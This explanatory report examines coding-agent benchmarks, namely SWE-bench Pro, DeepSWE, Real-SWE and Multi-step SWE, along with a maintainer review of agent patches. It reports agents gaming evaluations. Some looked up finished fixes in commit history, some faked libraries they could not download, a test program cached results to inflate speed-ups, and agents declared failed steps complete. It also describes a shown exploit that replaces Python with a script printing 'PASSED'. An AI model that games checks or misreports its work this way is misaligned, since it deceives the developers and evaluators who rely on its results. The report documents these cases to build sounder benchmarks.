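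The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. They come from projects such as Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, and Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books.

Deng and colleagues excluded tasks whose gold patches changed ten lines or fewer. The remaining gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with about 14 lines in Verified. A minority of very large patches probably raises the line average, since the paper reports only "over 100 tasks" with more than 100 changed lines.

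SWE-bench Pro limits each repository to 100 tasks, which prevents one project from dominating the score as Django does in Verified. Deng and colleagues also give a minimum of 50 tasks per repository, but that can't be true of the commercial set, which averages 15 per codebase.

### How two commits become a task

Deng and colleagues needed only a project's commit history, whereas the original SWE-bench pipeline needed a pull request linked to an issue. They looked for two consecutive commits where the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature. The older commit became the codebase given to the agent. They then split the changes between the two commits into a test patch and a gold patch, as SWE-bench does. A pair qualified if it yielded both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

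This method can use work that nobody ever described in an issue, so people have to write the task text. They write it in up to three parts:

- The problem statement describes the bug or feature in the style of a GitHub issue, using whatever the developers wrote in commit messages, pull requests and issues.
- The requirements list the behaviour that the tests check.
- The interface, which only some tasks have, gives the names of new functions and classes that the tests call.

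Engineers built each environment by hand and ran the tests several times with the gold patch to find tasks with unstable results. Reviewers then removed fail-to-pass tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

One task concerns BookWorm, the part of Open Library that looks up missing book details at Amazon and ISBNdb. The problem statement is a request to add Google Books as a fallback. The list of requirements includes a function named `stage_from_google_books` in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. The program must also log a warning and skip the record if Google Books returns several results for one ISBN. In Verified, a similar list could have prevented the trouble with pylint-4551 and its unmentioned `get_annotation` function.

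Deng and colleagues intended the problem statement to be enough on its own. When they tested this by removing the requirements and interfaces from the prompt, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores without the lists to false negatives, because a model may then choose a sound design that fails the tests. That probably explains much of the drop. But the lists also specify which cases to handle and where the code belongs, which a developer who had only the issue would have to work out. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores measure how well a model implements a detailed specification, rather than how well it resolves ambiguity.

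### From 23.3% to 80.3%

In the first published results, the best score on the public set was GPT-5's 23.3%, according to Scale AI's project page, *SWE-Bench Pro*. In a later version of the paper, the best scores are 43.6% on the public set (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 17.8% on the commercial set (Claude Opus 4.1). The 43.6% and 17.8% aren't comparable, because the tables cover different models and the runs probably had different limits. The project page lists almost the same public scores as the later paper for runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, compares the commercial scores with lower public scores, which match the paper's results for runs limited to 50 steps and $2.

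| Model | Public set, 50 steps | Public set, up to 250 steps | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | not given | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | not given | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | not given | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | not given | 3.6% |

If the 50-step runs are the right comparison, these models scored between 1 and 10 points lower on private code, not 26. The gap is more than three times its standard error for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but less than twice for Claude Opus 4.1. Models may do better on the public projects because they saw them in training, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with.

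Public scores then rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Part of that rise came from looser limits. Claude Sonnet 4, which was already available when the benchmark came out, resolved 42.7% of the tasks once it could take up to 250 steps. That is 19 points above the starting figure, or a third of the rise.

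The scaffold may account for more. In Scale Labs' own runs, the best score on the original public set is 61.5%, from Muse Spark 1.1. The 80.3% score came from agents built on Claude Fable 5, which the leaderboard doesn't include, so the 19-point gap reflects different models as well as different set-ups.

### Does a licence keep solutions out of training data?

Copyleft licences such as the GPL let anyone use and change a program, but require anyone who distributes a changed version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that this would deter companies from training commercial models on the code. Scale Labs still says such code is unlikely to have entered those companies' training data.

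A licence can't stop anyone from downloading a public repository, and the argument also depends on how model developers interpret their legal duties. Few of them publish their training data, so outsiders can't check what it contains.

The best available evidence is indirect. Before recommending SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could recall material from it, as it had done with Verified. It found some cases, so the licences had not kept everything out of training data. These cases were rarer and less severe than on Verified, and none included a complete gold patch.

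That result fits the licence defence but doesn't confirm it. Reciting a complete patch is much harder when the average patch has 107 lines in four files. The patches that models recited from Verified were very short, such as the two changed lines in Django's username checks. SWE-bench Pro had also been online for only five months, while labelled copies of the older tasks had been up for more than two years. Either difference would reduce recall even if model developers ignored licences. A fair test would compare copyleft and permissively licensed projects of similar age and popularity, using patches of similar length. OpenAI made no such comparison and published no rates.

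The private sets offer better protection, though not equally. Outsiders can't have trained on the startups' code unless it leaked. The held-out projects are public, so a model may have been trained on their code and even the fixes. Only the choice of tasks and their written text are secret. A model that did much better on the public set than on the held-out set would probably have been trained on the published tasks, but Scale Labs doesn't plan to put held-out results on its public leaderboards.

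The licence also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fix while it works, as several models did on the public set.

### Three audits of the tests

Shortly after OpenAI's recommendation, an independent reviewer used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen public tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task in NodeBB, web forum software, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass. The developers had only adapted old tests to a function's new inputs. Such tests fail on the old code because the inputs don't match, and they pass on the new code, so they count as fail-to-pass tests even though they don't check the new behaviour.

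In another task, the tests require a bug. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has a rule that checks whether a value is missing from a list. The rule should return true for the value 3 and the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, but the developers mistakenly made it behave like its opposite, and a test in the same commit passes only if it returns false. They corrected the mistake later, but the benchmark uses the earlier commit, so it rejects a patch that implements the rule correctly.

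The reviewer also found requirements that go far beyond what the tests check. These extra requirements make a task easier by describing the developers' solution, and a model that ignores them can still pass.

The second audit came from Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE. Datacurve used a language model to judge agents' patches, and its verdicts disagreed with the test results on 32% of them. By the judge's verdicts, the tests produced 8.5% false positives (wrong patches that passed) and 24% false negatives (correct patches that failed). These must be shares of all the patches reviewed, because if they were shares of the wrong and correct patches respectively, the overall disagreement could not exceed 24%.

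On those figures, the tests understate the agents' true success rate by 15.5 points:

$$p-s=24\%-8.5\%=15.5\%,$$

where $p$ is the share of patches that the judge considered correct and $s$ the share that passed. The judge can be wrong too, and Datacurve gains if a rival benchmark looks bad.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit was the most thorough of the three. An automated filter analyzed the prompt, the tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews.

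In one review, agents based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex investigated each task inside its environment. They could run the tests and study nearby code to see whether a developer could reasonably infer a missing detail. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and decided whether the task was broken. By this count, 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They had to form an opinion from the prompt, tests and gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

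OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Three also appeared in earlier audits: over-strict tests, underspecified prompts and low-coverage tests. The fourth is a misleading prompt, which points the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose prompt specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

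The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose them in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A task whose tests accept bad patches produces few failures, so the filter is less likely to flag it. That may be why low-coverage tests were the most common fault in the random sample but not in OpenAI's sample.

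The closest comparable figure for Verified is the 23% of tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged because their tests rejected some reasonable fixes. They didn't look for low-coverage tests, so the two benchmarks may be about equally faulty. SWE-bench Pro's written requirements were supposed to prevent these false negatives, but they didn't make it clearly more reliable.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months and didn't name a replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed it from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the commit history, according to The Decoder.

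### Passing more tasks than are sound

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% looks impossible. It corresponds to 587 of the 731 tasks, while the two reviews left far fewer sound ones:

$$731-200=531,\qquad 731-249=482.$$

Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the tasks the agents judged broken, or at least 105 of those the engineers judged broken.

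Some broken tasks can still be passed, however. A low-coverage test makes a task easier, because an incomplete patch can pass. The agents counted about 30 such tasks and the engineers about 69. Adding these to the sound tasks gives 561 by the agents' count and 551 by the engineers', or 76.7% and 75.4% of the benchmark. Both figures are below 80.3%, so at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers', must come from tasks with some other fault.

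A model can pass an overly strict test if its design happens to match the developers'. It may guess the missing detail from the project's conventions or remember it from training, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only` in Django. It may also find the finished fix during the run. When Jain prevented this, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 73.0%, below both ceilings, so looked-up fixes could explain much of the excess. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks to be broken when a careful programmer could solve them.

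Later tests by the benchmark's makers confirm that agents can sometimes pass a task despite a faulty prompt. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports on 27 tasks whose instructions needed repair. Before the repair, every agent set-up tested had failed 18 of them, but each of the other nine had been passed by at least one set-up.

### The repaired version

In October 2026, Scale AI responded to the audits by releasing a second version of the public set with Reflection AI, another AI company. The new version has 642 tasks.

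After an earlier round of repairs, the team ran two new audits. In the first, an agent compared each task's text with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed the results. In the second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the fault of the model or of the task. The second audit found 39 tasks that appeared faulty but that the first had missed. In one, from the security scanner Vuls, the text said to use the folder name when the program can't read an application's name, so two of the agents used `Sample.app`. The test requires `Sample`, but the text never mentioned removing the ending.

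Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks. Their main rule was that the text must state any new behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They didn't change tests to match the text, and normally dropped a task if its tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old text nor the gold patch, then tried to solve each repaired task. The repair counted only if this solution passed. A final review of the whole set led to further changes.

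| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Test requirement missing from the text | 119 | 22 |
| Text gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66% of the original set, overstates how many were unfair. For 223 of them, the team changed only grading files, often just to run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole suite. The other 257 tasks make up 35% of the original set, close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers reported.

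Some grading faults produced wrong verdicts. In 44 runs, Claude Opus 5 or the open model GLM-5.3 edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The grading program then couldn't install the tests, so the patch failed whether or not it was correct.

The old grading program also ran in the container the agent had used, so agents could cheat. An agent could leave the project's code untouched, replace Python with a script that prints "PASSED", and receive full marks. The team proved this with a scripted agent. Real agents sometimes faked a software library they couldn't download. The new version copies only the agent's patch into a fresh container and runs the tests there.

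After these repairs, Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four of the tasks, or 99.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest of the 11 systems in the paper, at 87.2%. The makers conclude that small differences between the strongest systems no longer reflect differences in ability.

The repair process may have raised some scores. One audit covered only tasks that Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 had failed, so it was more likely to find unfair failures than undeserved passes. This can't be the main reason for Opus 5's lead, because one version of GPT-5.6 had the same possible advantage and scored 95.5%. Some tests may also still be too lenient, since the team repaired or dropped 34 tasks whose tests checked too little, while OpenAI's engineers had counted about 69.

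To separate the leading systems, the makers also selected a Hard set of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Each task counts for about two percentage points, and choosing tasks that models had already failed guarantees that some models will do badly.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair by other researchers, who revised 102 tasks and blocked access to published solutions. With that access blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes.

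A score on SWE-bench Pro means little unless the version of the benchmark is reported with it. Scale AI's best listed score for the original public set is 61.5%, while Scale Labs lists 99.4% for the repaired set. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, records exactly which copy of each benchmark it examined, because the number of wrong passes depends on which faults the maintainers have already fixed.

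## Are tasks written for the test better than tasks taken from GitHub?

Tasks written for a benchmark are better in two ways. Their solutions aren't on the public web when the benchmark comes out, and their writers can make the tests match the request. But they are expensive to write, so the sets are small, and they reflect what a writer thought worth asking for, which may not be what any user needed. DeepSWE, released in May 2026, has the strongest tests of this kind that outsiders have examined, though an audit found possible gaps in about a third of its tasks. Two benchmarks from later in 2026 make different compromises: Real-SWE uses private company code, and Multi-step SWE follows the public history of real projects.

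### The case for writing new tasks

In a task taken from GitHub, developers wrote the request, the solution and the tests for purposes other than testing models. Rewriting the request fixes only some of the resulting problems. SWE-bench Pro has human-written requirements, but OpenAI still judged about 30% of its public tasks broken.

An author who writes a task from scratch can decide what the program should do, state it in the prompt and test exactly that. If the solution is never merged into the real project, there is no merged pull request for a model to train on or an agent to look up. The author can also make the task as large as the benchmark needs.

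Writing tasks for the test takes people who know the code. Datacurve commissions DeepSWE's tasks from software engineers, who compete for bounties on a platform called Shipped. Shi (2026), an engineer at the company, says in the talk *DeepSWE* that many of the task writers are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write about. By contrast, Guo and colleagues used agents to turn GitHub issues into valid tasks for less than five cents each.

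Having experts write the tasks makes realistic requests more likely, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the changes. A task taken from GitHub at least records work that somebody did and a project accepted. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) argues that expert-written tasks in general, however well designed, aren't the tasks that engineers in companies actually have to do.

### How DeepSWE works

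DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories, in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Most repositories supply a single task, so no project can dominate the score. Datacurve chose active projects with more than 500 stars on GitHub. It gave VentureBeat these averages for its own benchmark and for SWE-bench Pro:

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
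| Lines added by the reference solution | 120 | 668 |
| Files changed by the reference solution | 5 | 7 |

DeepSWE's solutions are about 5.5 times as long, and its prompts are less than half as long. Each prompt describes the behaviour the user wants and leaves the agent to find the right files and design the change. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, reports that some task ideas came from unresolved GitHub issues, but the solutions are new.

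The tests check only behaviour that is visible from outside the code. Shi's talk uses the example of a function called `runHook`, which should run a piece of code supplied by the user and wait for it to finish, even if that code pauses along the way. A test for the second part could look like this:

```ts
let finished = false;
await runHook(async () => {
  await pause(10);
  finished = true;
});
assert(finished);
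```

The prompt has to give the name `runHook`, because users will call it. It doesn't have to mention helper functions, since the test never calls them. This avoids the problem of unmentioned function names that occurred in pylint-4551. Datacurve also has agents attempt each task before accepting it. A language model flags cases that the tests might misjudge, and a person corrects them.

According to Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, Datacurve runs each model in mini-SWE-agent without internet access and has it attempt every task four times. An attempt fails if it runs out of time or overflows the model's context window, but it isn't counted if the provider's service breaks down.

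### The first scores

GPT-5.5 led at launch with 70%. Datacurve revised the benchmark in June, and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) gives results for both versions:

| Model, at its best setting in the table | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 30% |
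| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | not listed |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 come from VentureBeat's launch report. Model scores in that report spanned 70 points on DeepSWE and about 30 on SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve says the wider range is closer to what developers experience. However, *When the Ruler Is Wrong* points out that a harder test can spread models out without being more accurate.

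The two benchmarks also differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in scores to one cause. Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE required it to write more than five times as much code from a much shorter description, which could explain the drop by itself. VentureBeat instead takes the drop as a sign that weaker models had been benefiting from easy and possibly leaked tasks.

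The wording of the instructions also matters. SWE-bench Pro's standard prompt tells agents not to modify the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in 28% and 18% of their attempts. DeepSWE's prompts have no such instruction, and both models wrote and ran new tests in more than 80% of their attempts. An agent that tests its own work can correct mistakes before submitting, so the additional testing probably helped both models on DeepSWE.

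Datacurve also had a language model sort the failures. Claude models missed stated requirements more often than any other model family. In about two thirds of those failures, the prompt listed parallel behaviours (such as a synchronous and an asynchronous version) and the agent built only one. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest requirements.

### How reliable are DeepSWE's tests?

Datacurve reports that its tests are almost always right. It drew 30 tasks at random, collected three attempts at each from ten model set-ups, and had a language model judge whether the code in each of the 900 attempts did the job. The tests accepted patches the judge considered wrong in 0.3% of attempts and rejected patches it considered correct in 1.1%. For SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure gave 8.5% and 24%, respectively.

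These percentages measure how often the tests disagreed with a judge whose accuracy nobody has established, so they aren't true error rates. According to AI Engineer's summary of Shi's talk, Datacurve's later technical report also describes them as disagreement. The contrast between the benchmarks is more believable than the exact figures, because both were judged in the same way and a merely careless judge would have disagreed with both sets of tests. The judge could still favour one style of task, and Datacurve, which sells training data, gains if AI developers accept its tasks as better. The company has published its tasks and the agents' runs, so others can check.

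Kim did so within a week. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each reference solution against the tests for its own task, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. At first all 113 failed, because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. With that installed, four still failed, including when run alone:

- `langchain-request-coalescing`
- `narwhals-rolling-window-suite`
- `prometheus-transactional-reload-status`
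- `skrub-duration-encoding`

Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave varying results, or other software had changed since Datacurve built the containers. If the tasks were broken, the highest fair score would be about 96.5%. Kim also looked for an earlier public version of one task's solution and found none, which supports the claim of originality for one of the 113 tasks.

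Version 1.1 came out two weeks after Kim's audit. Datacurve fixed software versions that had drifted and removed tests whose results varied, addressing two of the three causes Kim had suggested. The rest of the revision is the closest thing to a direct answer to critics. Agents now commit their changes, and the grading program applies them in a fresh container, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the test software. The grader also records every required test by name and counts any that don't run as missing.

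Datacurve also removed later project history. In the first version, an agent might have found a solution there if the project had since added a similar feature. The company searched the projects and found no such case as of June 5, so this kind of cheating probably didn't affect the early scores.

The most thorough outside audit, *Veritas* (2026), looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept incomplete work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues first excluded seven tasks, four (possibly the ones Kim found) because the reference solution failed on their machines and three because its result varied. For each of the remaining 106, they removed one hunk (a single block of neighbouring changes in a patch) at a time from the reference solution and ran the tests. In 36 tasks, or 34%, at least one of these shortened patches still received full marks.

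This figure and the 0.3% measure different things. Zhang and colleagues asked whether any incomplete patch could pass, while Datacurve used a judge to estimate how often agents had submitted one that did. If incomplete patches can pass on a third of the tasks, Datacurve's sample should have included about ten such tasks, with about 300 attempts. The judge found only about three wrong passes in all 900 attempts. Either agents seldom leave out the part that the tests don't check, or the judge missed cases.

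Some of the 36 gaps may also be harmless, because a hunk can consist of documentation, and Zhang and colleagues treat every patch that is missing a hunk as incomplete. When they removed single lines instead, the patches for 50 tasks still got full marks, but in at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so they left that count out of their main result. They still call DeepSWE's tests the strongest of the official graders they examined.

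### New only once

By autumn, the leading scores had moved close together. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026), a catalogue of published results, includes these:

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Date recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | October 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | October 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | November 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | September 22 |
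| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve | September 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | Datacurve | September 22 |

The top ten entries in the catalogue are within 5.3 points, or six tasks, of each other. Datacurve had criticised SWE-bench Pro for the same crowding of scores. Some developers also used their own scaffolds, which makes the closest comparisons even less reliable.

The margins of error on the leaderboard make small gaps between models look more certain than they are. *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, the launch announcement, gives GPT-5.5 a margin of 4 points either way. According to Epoch AI, this margin, like those on SWE-rebench, covers only variation between repeated runs. The choice of 113 tasks could move a score near 75% by up to 8 points either way. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some, but not necessarily all, of that error.

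DeepSWE's solutions can also leak into training data now. Before May, nobody could have trained a model in the first table on them unless Datacurve had shared them. But anyone can now download the benchmark from Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, including the reference solutions and the tests. The agent can't see these during a run, but a developer could include them in a later model's training data, deliberately or by accident. The autumn scores therefore lack the protection that the launch scores had. Keeping some tasks private or replacing them regularly would restore that protection, but it would mean paying experts again.

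Critics quoted in *When the Ruler Is Wrong* suspect that Datacurve's business plan is to release a benchmark and then sell developers the data to do well on it. Shi says that Datacurve uses DeepSWE to test whether its training data improves models. A developer could gain an advantage without any leak by buying similar tasks written by some of the same authors, though no evidence has emerged that this has happened. The benchmark has still gained acceptance, and Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents.

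DeepSWE also covers a narrow range of work. Shi acknowledges that it has too few tasks about finding bugs or reorganising code, and it has none in Java or C++. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, consists mostly of bug fixes.

### Real-SWE: private code and real business rules

Specific Labs released Real-SWE in September 2026. The benchmark uses code licensed from companies with products in use, including an event-invitation app with more than 200,000 users and a service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, which guards against models already knowing the repositories as well as recalling the tasks.

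One published task is to repair a billing service that charges no tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the error and still issue the invoice. After payment, the program must file the sale with the tax service under the invoice's number. The agent works with simulated copies of the tax service and a database, and has to find the company's rules in its code and tools.

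Specific Labs requires the prompt to state everything the tests check, unless an agent could reasonably discover it, so the old dispute about what counts as reasonable can still arise. The billing prompt also lists the addresses of the simulated services, which somebody must have added for the benchmark, so the requests are not entirely unedited company tickets.

Eight models attempted each task eight times, most of them in their developer's own scaffold. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had both scored about 74% on DeepSWE. Their lower scores here suggest that company code is harder for them, but the scaffolds and tasks also differ between the two benchmarks.

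Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 27, and those four extra successes could all come from a single task. If a model either always or never solved each task, the standard error of a 38.8% score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.388\times 0.612}{10}}\approx 15\text{ points},$$

and mixed results would make it smaller. The results are good evidence that leading agents often fail on this sort of work and poor evidence about which agent is best. Private code also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the audits that exposed faults in DeepSWE.

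### Multi-step SWE: building on the agent's own code

In all the benchmarks so far, somebody else wrote the code that the agent has to change. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) give an agent 5 to 15 requests in a row on one project. Each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, so a clumsy design or an unnoticed bug stays in the project. Their company, Klavis AI, published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 69 chains of requests with 574 requests in total, and most requests have a two-hour limit.

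In one chain, the agent starts with the manual for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and no code. It has to write a Java program that runs Lua 5.1, then update it for each later version up to 5.5. In other chains, the agent adds the features of successive releases to a project, moves an old application to newer frameworks, or speeds up one part of a library after another.

Zeng and colleagues took the requests from public specifications, release notes and the behaviour of existing programs, and wherever possible they took the tests from the same material, such as Lua's official test suite. Like DeepSWE's tests, theirs use only the finished program's external interface. Basing the requests on changes that real projects went through reduces the influence of an author's taste, but it gives up DeepSWE's main advantage, because a model may have trained on the later versions. To limit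 this, the researchers block internet access in 56 of the 69 chains and alter some public tests so that remembered outputs are wrong.

They also tested their own graders by trying to cheat them. One trial program for the encryption library BoringSSL stored its results and returned them when the same input came up again. It appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call.

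An agent solves a chain only if it passes every step. In an optimisation step, it must keep the library's output correct and beat the speed-up of the reference solution, so a substantial improvement can still earn nothing. Nine models attempted each chain four times. The results for five of them were:

| Model | Chains solved | 95% interval | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 11.6–25.7% | 56.8% |
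| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 9.8–26.1% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 5.8–15.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 2.9–12.0% | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 0.0–4.0% | 13.9% |

Every model failed 38 of the 69 chains on every attempt. The all-or-nothing rule lowers scores, but failures also cluster. If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independent of the other steps, it would complete about 1% of eight-step chains ($0.568^8\approx 0.011$). Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure.

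Either faulty code carried forward or a mixture of easy and hard chains would produce this pattern. Telling the two apart would require starting agents at a later step with correct code from the reference solution, an experiment that Zeng and colleagues plan but haven't run. For now, the benchmark shows that agents rarely finish a long chain, but not how much errors in their own earlier code contribute to this.

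Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12% of the failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. In a sample of final reports, agents declared 52% of failed steps complete without mentioning any problem, and in another 26% they listed specific defects but stopped anyway. Many agents had checked their work only against public examples or their own tests. In one chain about laying out web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test, but its program got the sizes of floats (elements that text flows around) wrong. Only two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

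Multi-step SWE can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't show which of the top two is better. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by less than one point, and the interval around each score is more than 14 points wide. The 574 steps narrow those intervals less than 574 separate tasks would, because steps in the same chain tend to succeed or fail together. Comparisons between kinds of work use even less data, with 13 chains for moving applications to new frameworks and 18 for optimisation. Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the optimisation attempts and 1.3% of the version upgrades, so a different mix of chains could have put it first.

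## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

Maintainers would reject more than half of the passing patches as submitted, at least those from 2024 and 2025 agents. Figures from METR (2026) imply that maintainers would have merged about 37% of the ag

patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Two newer benchmarks are meant to grade what reviewers look for, and the best models score about 40 to 45% on them.

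### What the tests leave out

Maintainers have to look after the code they merge, so they care whether a patch follows the project's style, reuses existing functions, leaves unrelated code alone and updates the documentation. They also look for side effects in code the tests don't cover.

A patch for the Django username bug could leave both faulty patterns as they are, add a separate check for line breaks in each place, and reformat the rest of the file. It would still pass every test. A reviewer would probably ask why the author hadn't simply changed the patterns, and would want the reformatting removed.

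### METR's study of maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The maintainers reviewed all the patches that had passed the tests in Epoch AI's runs with five models, as well as 47 randomly chosen human patches.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the reviews were lenient in those respects.

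Write $g$ for the share of tasks on which a model's patch passes the tests, and $m$ for the share on which a maintainer would also merge it. To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers, METR divided $m$ by the 68% that human patches achieved:

$$\text{gap}=g-\frac{m}{0.68}.$$

The gap averaged 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment it was 34.9 points. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 cases, or 56%. Subtracting the unadjusted gap from 56% gives roughly 21%, the share of cases in which maintainers would have merged the patch. Dividing 21 by 56 gives the 37% above.

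The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be 18 to 30 points.

The gap varies between projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn and 23.3 in Sphinx to 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their figures reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

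Many of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough to merge. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore repeated the comparison, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests alone, so most of their rejected patches needed more than minor changes.

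### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code, failure to fix the issue, and a remainder with no recorded reason. Better tests also uncover patches that passed despite damaging other code or failing to fix the issue. Patches rejected for poor quality work, but reviewers still don't want them.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue properly. Maintainers judged Claude Opus 4 only slightly better than 3.7 Sonnet, because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

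METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
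| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed almost equally often, but maintainers judged their patches very differently. The exact minutes in the last column mean little, because they are all extrapolated below the shortest time band in Verified, "under 15 minutes".

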